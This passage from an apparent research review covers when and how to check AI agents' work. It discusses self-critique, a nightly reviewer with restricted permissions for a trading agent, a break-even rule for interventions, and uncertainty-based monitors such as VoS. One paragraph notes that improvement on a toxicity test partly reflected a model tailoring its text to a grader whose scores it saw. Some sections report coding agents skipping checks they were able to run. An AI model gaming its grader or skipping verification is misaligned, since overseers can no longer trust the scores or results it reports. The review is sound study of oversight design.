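Gou and colleagues conclude that feedback from tools is crucial to consistent improvement. Their results on factual questions support this, since almost all of the gain on HotpotQA disappeared without the search engine. But in mathematics, ChatGPT made most of its gain without the interpreter. One likely reason is that an interpreter shows only what a program computes. If the model has misread the problem, its program can run without an error and still return the wrong number.

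An older model, text-davinci-003, fits their conclusion better. After self-critique, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.1% to 68.3% without the interpreter but rose to 72.2% with it. On another set of arithmetic problems, however, its accuracy fell by 3.3 points with or without the interpreter. In the toxicity test, the service that scored the drafts for the critique also graded the final text, so the improvement shows in part that a model can adjust its writing to a grader whose scores it has seen.

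Checking every answer can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Gou and colleagues tested a version in which the model revised only the answers that an answer key marked wrong. On AmbigNQ, this raised ChatGPT's accuracy to 69.6%, compared with 62.0% when it reviewed everything. If the whole difference consists of right answers that the review spoiled, then reviewing everything corrected about 37% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 15% of the right ones. Accuracy still rose substantially because nearly half of the first answers were wrong. With a model that is right nine times out of ten, the same two rates would lower accuracy.

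The model's first idea can still affect what the search engine finds, because the model writes the query. If the model has confused two people with the same name, it may search for the wrong one and find a page that seems to confirm its answer.

### A nightly review that cannot trade

A more recent system applies the same idea to an agent that runs for weeks. *AllPath* (Tian Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a practice account, with live market prices but no money at stake. Ordinary code watches the prices and acts on rules kept in strategy files. After the market closes each day, the software opens a separate session in which Claude Opus 5 reviews what happened.

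The session opens with a briefing compiled by code. It lists completed trades and their actual prices, rules that changed state, how each holding moved, and decisions awaiting approval, along with the full text of every strategy. The model therefore doesn't have to rely on a trading agent's account of the day, although the briefing also includes summaries of recent reviews, which could carry an old assumption forward. The model can investigate further with read-only tools, for up to 12 rounds by default, and then writes a report.

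The reviewer has no tool for placing or approving an order. It can save notes to the agent's memory, but its only direct way of changing a strategy is to propose a revision. Code checks that the strategy has not changed since the model read it and that the proposal does not alter who may authorise trades or whether the strategy is active. The argument from fixation ignores the risk that the reviewer can be wrong too, and these limits deal with that risk. A mistaken review does no damage until a person or a rule accepts its proposal.

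The first revision fixed an error that might have gone unnoticed without the review. A strategy for buying Nvidia stock was supposed to stop once the holding reached a set percentage of the portfolio. In the file, the target was a decimal, 0.2, but one of the limits was 12, meaning 12%. Read as a decimal, 12 means 1,200%, so the limit could never take effect. The model detected the mismatch and proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2, which the operator approved.

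For the first two and a half weeks, every proposal needed the operator's approval. The model made six. The operator approved four and rejected two, both of which would have added purchases near the current price after a rise. Both had passed the code's checks, but the operator thought chip shares move in cycles and that it was better to wait for the price to fall. The median decision took 8.8 hours, which is acceptable for a long-term strategy but too slow for an agent in the middle of a coding task.

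The operator then let the nightly proposals take effect automatically if they passed the code's checks. Over the next five weeks, 56 revisions took effect and the code rejected none. The agent added 19 rules in this way, and the operator later removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after they took effect. The removals suggest that the operator still disagreed with the model often, only later, though Tian Zhang points out that a removal does not prove that a rule was wrong. The operator, who was the only person to judge the agent's proposals, is also the study's first author and so was not independent of the project.

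A briefing compiled by code removes the agent's interpretation of events, but it can still be wrong if the underlying records are wrong. In one incident, all four live strategies had the status "draft" for days. The software monitored only active strategies, so the rules for selling shares after a large fall were not in force, yet every screen displayed the strategies as normal. In another, the broker's system returned a success code without an order number, and AllPath recorded trades that did not exist. The operator found both problems by hand. AllPath now displays a "not monitored" badge on any unmonitored strategy, which is similar to the better displays that Woods and Cook recommend for control rooms.

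AllPath's software development process also included a check with an outside trigger and an outside reviewer. Before any change went in, an independent reviewer had to try to break it by attacking it, not just by reading the code. In one such attack, the reviewer found that approving an old proposal could silently undo a newer, safer setting. Of the 20 defects and incidents that Tian Zhang catalogued, this review caught 13 before the changes took effect, and six were found only in operation. Nobody measured how many of the 13 the builder would have found alone.

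## The case for checking only where a check is likely to help

Any check can spoil good work, whoever carries it out. The untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, spoiled some of its right answers in mathematics when it reviewed them. AllPath limits what a reviewer can do, whereas people who hold the third view would limit when a review takes place. They would check only where this is likely to correct more mistakes than it introduces, and simple arithmetic can show where that is.

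### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the chance that a run is failing, *r* the recovery rate and *h* the harm rate. A check then rescues the run with probability *p*·*r* and spoils it with probability (1 − *p*)·*h*. It raises the success rate if

*p*·*r* > (1 − *p*)·*h*, or equivalently *p* > *h*/(*r* + *h*).

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measure the rates by running an agent on the same tasks with and without a check, then counting how many outcomes change from failure to success and how many from success to failure.

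Suppose a check rescues 20% of failing runs and spoils 5% of successful ones. The break-even failure rate is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. In 1,000 runs, the check has these effects:

| Runs failing without the check | Rescued | Spoiled | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 45 | −2.5 points |
| 200 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 300 | 60 | 35 | +2.5 points |

So a check that works as well as before can become harmful when the agent improves. If a new model cuts the agent's failure rate from 30% to 10%, a check that used to raise the success rate by 2.5 points now lowers it by 2.5, unless the check's harm rate also falls. Fixed reminders and completion gates apply to runs at every level of risk, so under the rule, whether they help depends on the agent's overall failure rate.

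Checks also take time and money. If a success is worth *V* more than a failure and a check costs *c*, the check is worth running when *V* × (*p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*h*) is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1% of *V*, the break-even failure rate in the example rises from 20% to 24%. The stakes can differ from step to step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the examples of opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and emailing the wrong person, which may not be.

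This check can still help an agent that fails only 10% of the time if it is used only on runs that are likely to be failing. Suppose that, out of 1,000 runs, a detector flags 60 of the 100 failing ones and 90 of the 900 successful ones, so that 40% of the flagged runs are failing. Checking only the flagged runs rescues 12 and spoils four or five, whereas checking all 1,000 spoils 25 more than it rescues. This calculation assumes that the failing runs the detector flags are as easy to rescue as other failing runs, which may not be true.

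### Uncertainty as the trigger

The model's own uncertainty is an obvious signal to consider for deciding where to check. A language model assigns a probability to every token it generates, and it can also output an estimate of its confidence.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AUQ, that uses the agent's stated confidence to decide when to check an action. At each step, the agent writes an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation of what it is unsure about. If the confidence reaches a threshold, 0.85 by default, the harness lets the action go ahead. Otherwise it holds the action back and asks the agent to address the concerns it has just described. The agent then produces three new proposals in parallel, each with up to three rounds of revision. The harness adds up the confidence behind each distinct action and carries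 out the one with the highest total.

On 140 household tasks in ALFWorld, AUQ raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3%. It solved 20 tasks that the plain agent had failed, a recovery rate of 39%, and failed five that the plain agent had solved, a harm rate of 6%. At those rates, the check would raise the success rate of any agent that fails more than about 13% of the time. Reflection at every step reached only 66.4%, but AUQ also samples several proposals and keeps a record of earlier doubts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. In some failing runs, the agent talked itself into a wrong plan during reflection and became more confident in it.

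Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, use token probabilities, and let a stronger model take over the uncertain steps. A small model proposes an action, and the harness computes

*u* = −(1/*L*) × Σ log *pᵢ*

where *L* is the number of tokens in the action and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to each token. If every token had a probability of 0.9, *u* is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is about 0.7. When *u* exceeds a threshold, a large model chooses the action for that step. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold on 100 practice episodes so that the small model would hand over about five steps per episode.

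On ALFWorld, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68.3% of episodes and GPT-5.2 in 78.3%. Combining them, with GPT-5.2 taking only the roughly 15% of steps chosen by uncertainty, raised success to 80.8%. The 400 episodes cost about $16 this way, compared with $9 for the small model alone and $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. Handing over steps at random reached 77.0%, so most of the gain over the small model came from letting a stronger model take some of the steps, and choosing them by uncertainty added just under four points.

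*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) describes an earlier system that uses uncertainty to restart conversations between agents when they seem likely to fail. It reports that these restarts raised success in a detective game by up to 10 points.

High uncertainty does not always mean that extra thinking will help. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that the relationship between a model's token-level uncertainty and the benefit of extra computation is positive in some model families and negative in others. On a set of factual claims, a method that used a fixed uncertainty rule and a vote among five samples used 16 times as much computation as running the small model Qwen3-4B without any trigger, and it lowered the success rate from 37.0% to 32.2%.

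### Accurate warnings that did not prevent failure

Vasudev and colleagues built an accurate predictor of agents' failures, but found that acting on its warnings usually made the agents perform worse. They trained a small critic model on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labeled with whether the run eventually succeeded. On new tasks, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94, which means it had about a 94% chance of giving a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

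The critic intervened when it put the chance of failure above 60%, up to three times per run. In one version, the harness undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, the harness kept the action but warned the agent that this might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tried each version with and without an adjustment to the critic's probabilities. The table compares success rates without the critic and with the best of the four variants. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches and other tools.

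| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.0% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

In every spoiled run that Vasudev and colleagues examined, the agent on its own had the right answer within its first step or two. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man", Qwen-3-8B immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". After three interventions, it returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling that the question required. Other agents abandoned a correct answer to search the web, and the searches set off more warnings until the agents ran out of steps. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended without any answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

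The critic also intervened too often. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, it intervened at least three times on 78 of them, although Qwen-3-8B alone failed only 42. A detector can have a high AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases, and still flag many good runs. With the critic, Qwen-3-8B scored below its unassisted 57% at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. Interrupting at random steps, at the same rate as the critic, gave 49%, close to the critic's 51%.

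Even with perfect prediction of which runs would fail, having the critic intervene in just those runs would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4.0 to 7.7 points, because agents seldom recovered after an intervention. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points, though that requires a way to tell which result is better.

These warnings were a weak form of review because they did not identify the fault. A critic that reports a specific fault, as in the regex-log example, may well have a higher recovery rate. But more elaborate feedback is not always better. When the agent's own model added an explanation to the warning, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

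The critic did help a little on ALFWorld, where the agents mostly failed. In a pilot on 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B had a recovery rate of 12% and a harm rate of 56%, giving a break-even failure rate of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a gain, and the full test on 202 tasks found one of 2.8 points. The rule is simple arithmetic and always holds for the runs that supplied its rates, so it needs testing on new runs, where the rates may differ. This one correct forecast came from the same benchmark as the pilot, and its harm rate rested on very few runs, because the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each pass.

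A risk score also doesn't measure whether an intervention can still change the outcome. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and stopping. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing the task over was best in 46% of cases and stopping was best in 48%. When stopping was best, the run could usually no longer be saved.

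Correcting the scores does not separate the two groups. Zhang, Wan and colleagues adjusted one confidence score until its probabilities closely matched the actual failure rates, but the decisions based on it did not improve. The adjustment kept the runs in the same order, so a threshold could only divide them in the ways it could before.

Changing what the detector learned to predict did help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues kept the same inputs and the same kind of model, but trained the detector to predict how well a run turned out after a handover instead of whether it had failed. The average loss compared with the best available action fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

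They then tested controllers that could hand tasks over to GPT-5.4, using 300 new tasks. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller that had learned from the outcomes of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. When every task was handed over, 40% succeeded. Both controllers could abandon a task, so the second may have done better partly because it gave up on fewer tasks that could still have succeeded.

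Choosing when to check helps little if the check itself is weak. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that when a small model only checked and redid its own answer, using outcomes to learn when to check produced a small gain on GSM8K and no gain distinguishable from chance on HotPotQA.

### Trying an intervention at every step

These experiments tested interventions only at selected points, so they could not show whether another step in the same run would have been better. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tried them all. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, built on the open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a simulated online shop called WebShop, and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. Li and colleagues then went back to every step except the last, inserted a message, and let the agent continue to the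 end. They did this with four kinds of intervention, which produced about 82,000 continuations:

| Intervention | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Reflection | Its own model's assessment of progress towards the goal |
| Critic feedback | A critique and a corrected next action from a critic that can inspect a copy of the environment, or nothing if it finds no fault |
| Stronger model | A next action chosen by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
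| Memory-based guidance | A diagnosis and suggested actions from its own model, which has read a note on common failures in earlier runs |

Li and colleagues compared the results with 14 measures of uncertainty calculated from the agent's token probabilities. Together, these measures distinguished failing AppWorld runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73. They were much worse at identifying the step in a failing run where an intervention would help. The measures that best detected failure were not the best at locating that step, and for Qwen the two rankings were partly reversed.

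P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own action is correct. This measure was among the worst at detecting failing runs, but it was the most consistent guide to which step would benefit from a check. Even so, its ranking of the steps in a typical run correlated only weakly with the measured benefit of checking them (0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match).

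Choosing which run to check and choosing which step to check require different comparisons. A model may be uncertain throughout a hard task, which helps to distinguish that run from others but does not show which step to check. Uncertainty can also peak too late. Piatrashyn and colleagues found that their small model became more uncertain as it went further down a wrong path, so most handovers on ALFWorld came late in the episode.

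The step where an agent makes a mistake may not be the best place to intervene. In the AppWorld runs that an intervention could rescue, the first step judged wrong usually came in the last third of the run, but the most useful interventions came in the middle. Intervening at a step judged wrong helped less than intervening at one judged correct. Advice may work best before the agent has acted on a bad plan.

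Interventions also harmed successful runs. On AppWorld, when Li and colleagues applied the most damaging kind at a random step, it caused about 14% of Gemma's otherwise successful runs and 32% of Qwen's to fail. Without intervention, Gemma fails 31% of these tasks and Qwen fails 34.5%. By the break-even rule, an intervention this damaging would have to rescue 31% of Gemma's failing runs, or 61% of Qwen's, to leave the success rate unchanged.

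### A monitor with a limit on disturbance

Li and colleagues used the continuations to train a monitor called VoS ("value of steering"). It predicts how much memory-based guidance at each step would change the final score, using the 14 uncertainty measures and the step's position. Because it learns from both successful and failed runs, it can also predict that guidance would lower the score.

The monitor intervenes only if the predicted benefit reaches a threshold. Li and colleagues set this threshold with a "harm budget", the share of successful training runs in which the monitor may intervene. For each successful run, they record the highest benefit the monitor predicts at any point. With 100 such runs and a budget of 10%, they set the threshold so that the monitor would intervene only in the ten runs with the highest predictions. They choose the budget between 5% and 30% that gives the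 best score on the training runs. The budget limits how many successful runs the monitor intervenes in, but some of those runs may still succeed, and the limit may not hold exactly for new runs.

VoS can intervene during a run, at the first step that reaches the threshold. It can also wait until the run ends and, without access to the score, return to the step with the highest predicted benefit, but only if the harness can undo the agent's actions. The table compares both approaches with a simple policy that intervenes once in every run, at a step chosen from the training data. The figures are success rates in percent, except for WebShop, which gives partial credit.

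| Environment and agent | No intervention | One in every run | VoS during the run | VoS after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | between 69.0 and 73.4 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 55.6 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 76.6 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

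VoS did better than no intervention in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 7.8 points, or 4.9 without Qwen's results on ALFWorld. Some of the gain came just from rerunning part of the task. When Li and colleagues reran from the same steps without adding a message, they got about half of Gemma's 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld after the run.

They also tested the triggers from five earlier methods, including AUQ and ReDAct, on the same runs. VoS beat the best of them in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and by 2.9 points on average. The test used only the triggers, without AUQ's memory or its sampling of several proposals. AUQ's trigger had little variation in confidence to use, because Gemma gave its confidence as 1.0 at 86% of steps.

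With Qwen on ALFWorld, intervening in every run did nearly as well as VoS. It raised the success rate from 52.5% to 69.0%, compared with 71.1% for VoS. Qwen fails almost half of these tasks, so intervening in every run has many runs to rescue and fewer to spoil. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* reports a similar result on HotPotQA, where adding computation at every step brought 97.0% success, against 95.2% for a selective method that used about a quarter less computation. When adding computation takes few resources and rarely does harm, choosing when to add it may not be worth the effort.

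A high failure rate alone does not justify checking everything. Gemma and Qwen fail at similar rates on AppWorld, yet intervening in every run helped Gemma and lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points, probably because Qwen's successful runs were easier to spoil.

The kind of intervention mattered as well. When Li and colleagues built monitors for Gemma on AppWorld around each of the four, memory-based guidance added about 4.5 points and reflection added about one. The same model wrote both messages, but it also had the note on earlier failures when writing the guidance.

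### The need for outcome data

To apply the break-even rule, a developer needs to know how often checks rescue runs and how often they spoil them on similar tasks. Li and colleagues' method measures this in unusual detail, but it reruns the agent from every step with every intervention. It also requires an environment that the harness can return to an earlier state and access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

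Developers can collect less data by trying only the alternative actions whose results are most uncertain. In one ALFWorld experiment, Zhang, Wan and colleagues tried a quarter of the possible alternatives, chosen this way, and kept 92% of the benefit of trying them all.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests reviews without returning to earlier steps. The study used customer-service agents that look up accounts and change orders by calling software tools. Each time an agent proposed a call, the harness chose at random, with equal odds, whether to let it go ahead or send it first to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve the call, replace it, or ask the customer for more information. Because the choice was random, the difference in final success between reviewed and unreviewed calls of the same kind estimates the review's effect.

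Reviews helped an agent based on the small model GPT-5 nano when it was about to cancel an order or change the items in one. It was unclear whether they helped with changes of payment method. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only looked up information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing lookups of account details helped.

Researchers can also use the same data to estimate the effect of a rule such as "review every order change". Sawarni and colleagues did this for nine rules using 2,280 runs, then tested each rule directly in 456 new runs. All nine rules showed a benefit under both methods, and the two sets of estimates were broadly consistent.

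In a second set of tasks, on a simulated phone, reviewing calls related to time and calculations added an estimated 1.8 points, which could have been due to chance. Reviewing calls to one tool in that group, which builds timestamps, added 6.9 points. Sawarni and colleagues compared 49 groups of calls, so a few were likely to stand out by chance. They recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial.

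Small pilots can mislead for a similar reason. If the true harm rate is 5%, a pilot with 50 successful runs could easily find anywhere from zero to six spoiled runs. With a recovery rate of 20%, those results would put the break-even failure rate anywhere from zero to 37.5%, when the true figure is 20%. Vasudev and colleagues suggest pilots of 50 to 100 tasks, which can expose a disastrous check but may not show whether one with milder effects is worthwhile.

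Outcome data can also go out of date. A new model may fail less often, recover more easily or be harder to disrupt, and any of these differences would change the break-even calculation. Li and colleagues' monitor needs new continuations for each agent, set of tasks and kind of intervention, so the method is better suited to work that an agent repeats many times than to a task it does once.

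## Whether the one who errs knows when to check

A developer without outcome data can still let the agent decide when checks happen. This makes sense if the agent tends to doubt the steps it gets wrong. If wrong steps seem as sound to it as right ones, something else has to trigger the check. Experiments on doctors and on people solving puzzles have tested whether those who make mistakes can tell when to look again, and studies of language models have recorded how often and where models check themselves.

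### Doctors who could change any diagnosis

Researchers at McMaster University gave 16 written cases to 47 medical residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Each case had one correct diagnosis, and the residents were told they had 20 minutes for the whole set. They then went through all 16 again, with instructions to reconsider the evidence carefully before confirming or changing each diagnosis. Nobody told them which diagnoses were wrong or how to reconsider them. The researchers prompted the check, but each resident decided which cases deserved more thought.

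They gave most cases very little. On average, they had spent 97 seconds reading a case the first time, and they spent 17 seconds on it the second time. They changed 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%. The average resident had about nine diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, and changed one or two. The researchers scored each diagnosis from 0 to 2:

| First diagnosis | Share that the residents changed | Average effect of a change on the score |
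|---|---|---|
| Wrong (0) | 18% | +0.50 |
| Partly right (1) | 10% | +0.14 |
| Right (2) | 2% | about −0.8 |

The residents were fairly good at choosing what to change. About nine in ten of the diagnoses they changed were wrong or only partly right, compared with 59% of all their diagnoses. But they left more than four-fifths of the wrong ones alone, and the average score rose only from 1.20 to 1.22. A resident's doubt was therefore a good sign of an error, but its absence was weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. In Luo and colleagues' study, the coding agents' checks had the same weakness, though it was less extreme.

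The residents may not have been fixated. The McMaster researchers think most of them lacked the knowledge to recognise their errors, which Woods and Cook would not count as fixation. One result supports this. On the second pass, half the residents could reread the full case, while the others saw only the patient's main complaint and a photograph. Those with the full case changed more diagnoses but were no more accurate. If ignorance was the main problem, a better-timed check by the same doctor would not have helped much either. But 17 seconds is too short for a careful look, so the experiment cannot show what the residents would have found if they had thought longer.

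In earlier experiments, the experimenters decided how the doctors should reflect or which cases they could revise. One required doctors to work through the evidence for their first diagnosis and list alternatives on half of the cases. They needed two hours to diagnose 16 cases, and their accuracy on those cases was no better overall. In another, residents corrected some of their errors on a second look, but the experimenters had induced most of the errors and had chosen which cases the residents could revise. That experiment shows that a second look can help when somebody directs it at likely errors. The McMaster residents, who chose for themselves what to revise, mostly did not find their errors.

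### Breaks on schedule and breaks at will

Research on puzzles has compared self-chosen and imposed timing more directly, though for breaks from a problem, usually spent on another problem, rather than for checks of finished work. Choosing when to take a break requires a similar judgement, because someone pursuing a wrong idea must notice when to leave it.

Columbia Business School's *Stop stressing so much about multitasking* describes experiments by Jackson Lu, Modupe Akinola and Malia Mason, published in 2017. People worked on two creative tasks in a limited time. One group had to switch continually, another could switch whenever they liked, and a third switched once, halfway through. The group that had to keep switching did best, whether the aim was to produce many ideas or to solve problems with a single right answer. In further experiments, the researchers offered people an incentive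 to choose the schedule that would make them most creative, and the great majority did not choose continual switching.

FORRT's *"Switching On" creativity*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, reports that Parsons and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants in 2025. Their results supported the hypothesis they tested, and the groups' average scores followed the same pattern as in the original.

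An earlier experiment had found the opposite. In *The effect of interruptions and breaks on insight and impasses* (2008), people worked on insight problems, which are puzzles usually solved by seeing them in a new way. Some worked without a break, some had to switch at a set moment, and some switched when they chose. Those who chose their own breaks solved more problems and got stuck less often than those with imposed breaks. People with imposed breaks got stuck less often than those who worked straight through, but did not solve more problems.

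The two results seem to contradict each other about who should decide when to switch, but how often people switched might explain both. In the 2017 experiments, people who could switch at will did so less often than the group on a schedule. The scheduled group may have done better because it switched more, and not because somebody else chose the moments. The number of switches could also explain the 2008 result if the group that could switch whenever it liked switched more often than the group that had to switch at a set moment.

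Among the free switchers in the 2017 experiments, those who switched more often did better, according to Columbia Business School. This also fits this explanation, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because people who were doing well may have been more willing to switch.

But more switching does not always help. Sio, Lortie-Forgues and Marsh (2024), in *Effects of task characteristics and task-switching on remote associates test problem solving*, asked people to find a word that links three others, such as "match" for "stick", "maker" and "point". Each participant worked on one set of puzzles for 30 seconds each without a break, and on another set for the same time split into shorter turns, switching between puzzles. In the first study, 100 people solved 35% of the puzzles with three ten-second turns and 40% without switching. In the second, 150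 people had two 15-second turns and solved 34% either way.

Sio and colleagues suggest that the ten-second turns may have forced people to abandon a line of thought before they had finished. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because one recruited people in North America and the other in Britain, and some of the puzzles differed. They cast doubt on the benefit of imposed breaks, but they cannot show whether self-chosen breaks would have been better, because neither study had a group that could switch at will.

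An experiment could separate the two factors by pairing participants, with one switching at will and the other having to switch at the same moments. Both would switch equally often, but only one would have chosen the timing. None of these experiments did this, so the research on breaks does not settle whether the person working or someone else should decide the timing.

### Being stuck and feeling stuck

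The 2008 experiment is more useful for a distinction between fixation and impasse. At an impasse, a person has run out of ideas and knows it, which gives them a reason to stop. A fixated person has no such reason, because they still have ideas and producing them can feel like progress, even though the ideas all follow from the same wrong assumption.

The 2017 researchers describe fixation in much the same way. They told Columbia Business School that people often "get into a groove" because they are "generating different versions of the same basic idea". People who did not step away at regular intervals were more likely to write a "new" idea that closely resembled their last one. Gulf Times' *Want to be more creative?* quotes the researchers' warning that feeling "on a roll" might be "a false impression".

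This distinction may explain part of the disagreement. With an insight problem, people often run out of ideas, and those who are free to leave the problem can do so then. When the task is to list ideas, people can nearly always add one more variation, so they may never get a signal to stop. But the explanation is incomplete, because the 2017 researchers also found that imposed switching worked better on problems with one right answer, where people do get stuck.

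Evidence that breaks work by relieving fixation is also mixed. In Sio and colleagues' first study, successive wrong guesses were slightly less alike when people had to switch, which suggests that the interruptions loosened their thinking, yet these people solved fewer puzzles. If switching relieved fixation, it should also have helped most on puzzles whose clues bring many wrong words to mind. An earlier experiment had found that it helped most on misleading puzzles, but in these two studies its effect did not clearly depend on how many wrong words competed with the answer.

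The closest thing an agent has to an impasse is a visible failure, such as a failed test or a command that returns an error, which gives it a reason to look again without any outside rule. But the misplaced website produced no error message until the agent had built it, and the faulty date pattern passed all of the agent's own tests. An agent that waits for a sign of trouble would not have checked in either case, because it seemed to be making steady progress.

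### How often coding agents check without a prompt

Coding agents can run a test at any time, without waiting for an error. Yet the seven models that Zhang and colleagues studied seldom followed an edit with a recognisable check unless something prompted them. The rate ranged from 6.2% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 13.6% for MiniMax-M2.5. Also counting checks in the same turn as the edit raised the rates only to between 7.3% and 16.5%.

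The agents could check much more often when prompted. In another part of the experiment, the harness sent up to four reminders per run, either after an edit or a few turns later. The agents ran a recognised check within two turns of 58% to 81% of these reminders, depending on the model and the type of reminder. These figures are not directly comparable with the unprompted rates, because the unprompted count stopped at the next edit, so an agent that made four quick edits and then tested them all would get credit for only one check. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the agents often skipped checks they were able to run.

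Agents nearly always check their finished solution, and a half-written program may offer little to test, so this doesn't necessarily mean they should have checked after every edit. But a check at the end comes long after many of the errors. Zhao and colleagues found unverified assumptions behind many failures. These assumptions may be about the task or the agent's environment, and an agent can make one before it edits anything.

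A reminder can make an agent check sooner without making it check the right thing. In one task described by Zhang and colleagues, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to fix a document's layout by replacing words, using only permitted replacements. After a reminder, it confirmed that the document compiled but overlooked replacements that broke the rules. In another task, DeepSeek V4-Flash had to make a database query faster. After a reminder, it checked that the new query gave the same output as the old one but did not check the running time, which was still too long to meet the requirement.

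### Reasoning models that recheck what was right

Models that reason at length before answering seem to do the opposite and check themselves constantly. Long and colleagues had GPT-5 go through four such models' mathematics solutions and separate rethinks, where the model changed its approach, from rechecks, where it went back over an existing result. GPT-5 also judged whether each recheck had found a real mistake.

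Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. All four models commented on their own reasoning most often on MATH500, which is easier than the competition problems in the same study. In Qwen3-8B, the model that Long and colleagues report in most detail, rechecks also made up a larger share of these comments on the easier sets. If models checked mainly when they had good reason to doubt a result, both the comments and the share of rechecks should have been higher on the harder problems.

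The high rate of confirmation does not prove that the model checked in the wrong places. If 5% of its intermediate results were wrong, a model that rechecked results at random and caught every error it looked at would still confirm the earlier result 95% of the time. Showing that the checks were in the wrong places would also require the error rate among the results that the model did not recheck. The McMaster experiment allows that comparison because the researchers knew the right diagnosis for every case, but Long and colleagues labelled only the rechecks.

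They did test what happens when a model makes fewer rechecks. They collected about 10,000 earlier rechecks, with the reasoning around each one, and had GPT-5 label whether each had found an error. While the model worked on a new problem, a small classifier detected sentences that begin a recheck. For each one, the software retrieved the 30 most similar cases from the collection. If more than 80% of those had found no error, the software added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that the result needed no further checking, and the model usually moved on. The software did not interfere with rethinks.

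Long and colleagues compared this with leaving the model alone and with trying to stop every recheck. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems and the average reduction in the length of the reasoning:

| Model | No intervention | Stop every recheck | Stop those that past cases suggest are needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6%, 11% shorter | 81.4%, 9% shorter |
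| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2%, 11% shorter | 65.8%, 8% shorter |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2%, 13% shorter | 83.5%, 9% shorter |

Trying to stop every recheck lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.5 points. So the few rechecks that find a mistake matter, and a developer who cares more about right answers than about saving computation might reasonably keep them all. The true value of rechecking may be somewhat higher, because some models began the same check again despite the added sentence, especially when its wording was as weak as "No need to check".

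Selective stopping kept most of the savings and roughly maintained accuracy. The average gains of about half a point for Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B are probably too small to be meaningful, since QwQ-32B gained 4.2 points on one set of problems and lost 2.9 on another. When Long and colleagues required stronger evidence before stopping a recheck, accuracy rose and the savings shrank, which suggests that some rechecks that looked needless were useful.

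### Too few checks or badly placed ones

The apparent conflict between the results for coding agents and reasoning models may come from what each study measured. Zhang and colleagues counted commands, while Long and colleagues counted sentences in a chain of reasoning. An agent that went over its logic several times without running the program would have a low rate on the first measure and a high rate on the second. The two studies also used different models, and no experiment has yet measured both habits in the same agent.

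The evidence suggests that coding agents check too little early in a run, particularly assumptions that a single command could test. For reasoning models on mathematics problems, it suggests that checks are only loosely related to need. Models may recheck calculations so readily because doing so takes little effort and requires nothing outside their own text. But rechecking a calculation cannot reveal a problem in the agent's environment, such as a wrong directory. Asking agents to check more often may therefore produce more of the checks they already make.

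A harness also cannot just wait until the model seems unsure, since a model's uncertainty is only a weak guide to the step where help would be useful. In the method of Long and colleagues, the model proposes each check, but whether the check runs depends on an external record of past checks. The results suggest that this can prevent some needless checks.

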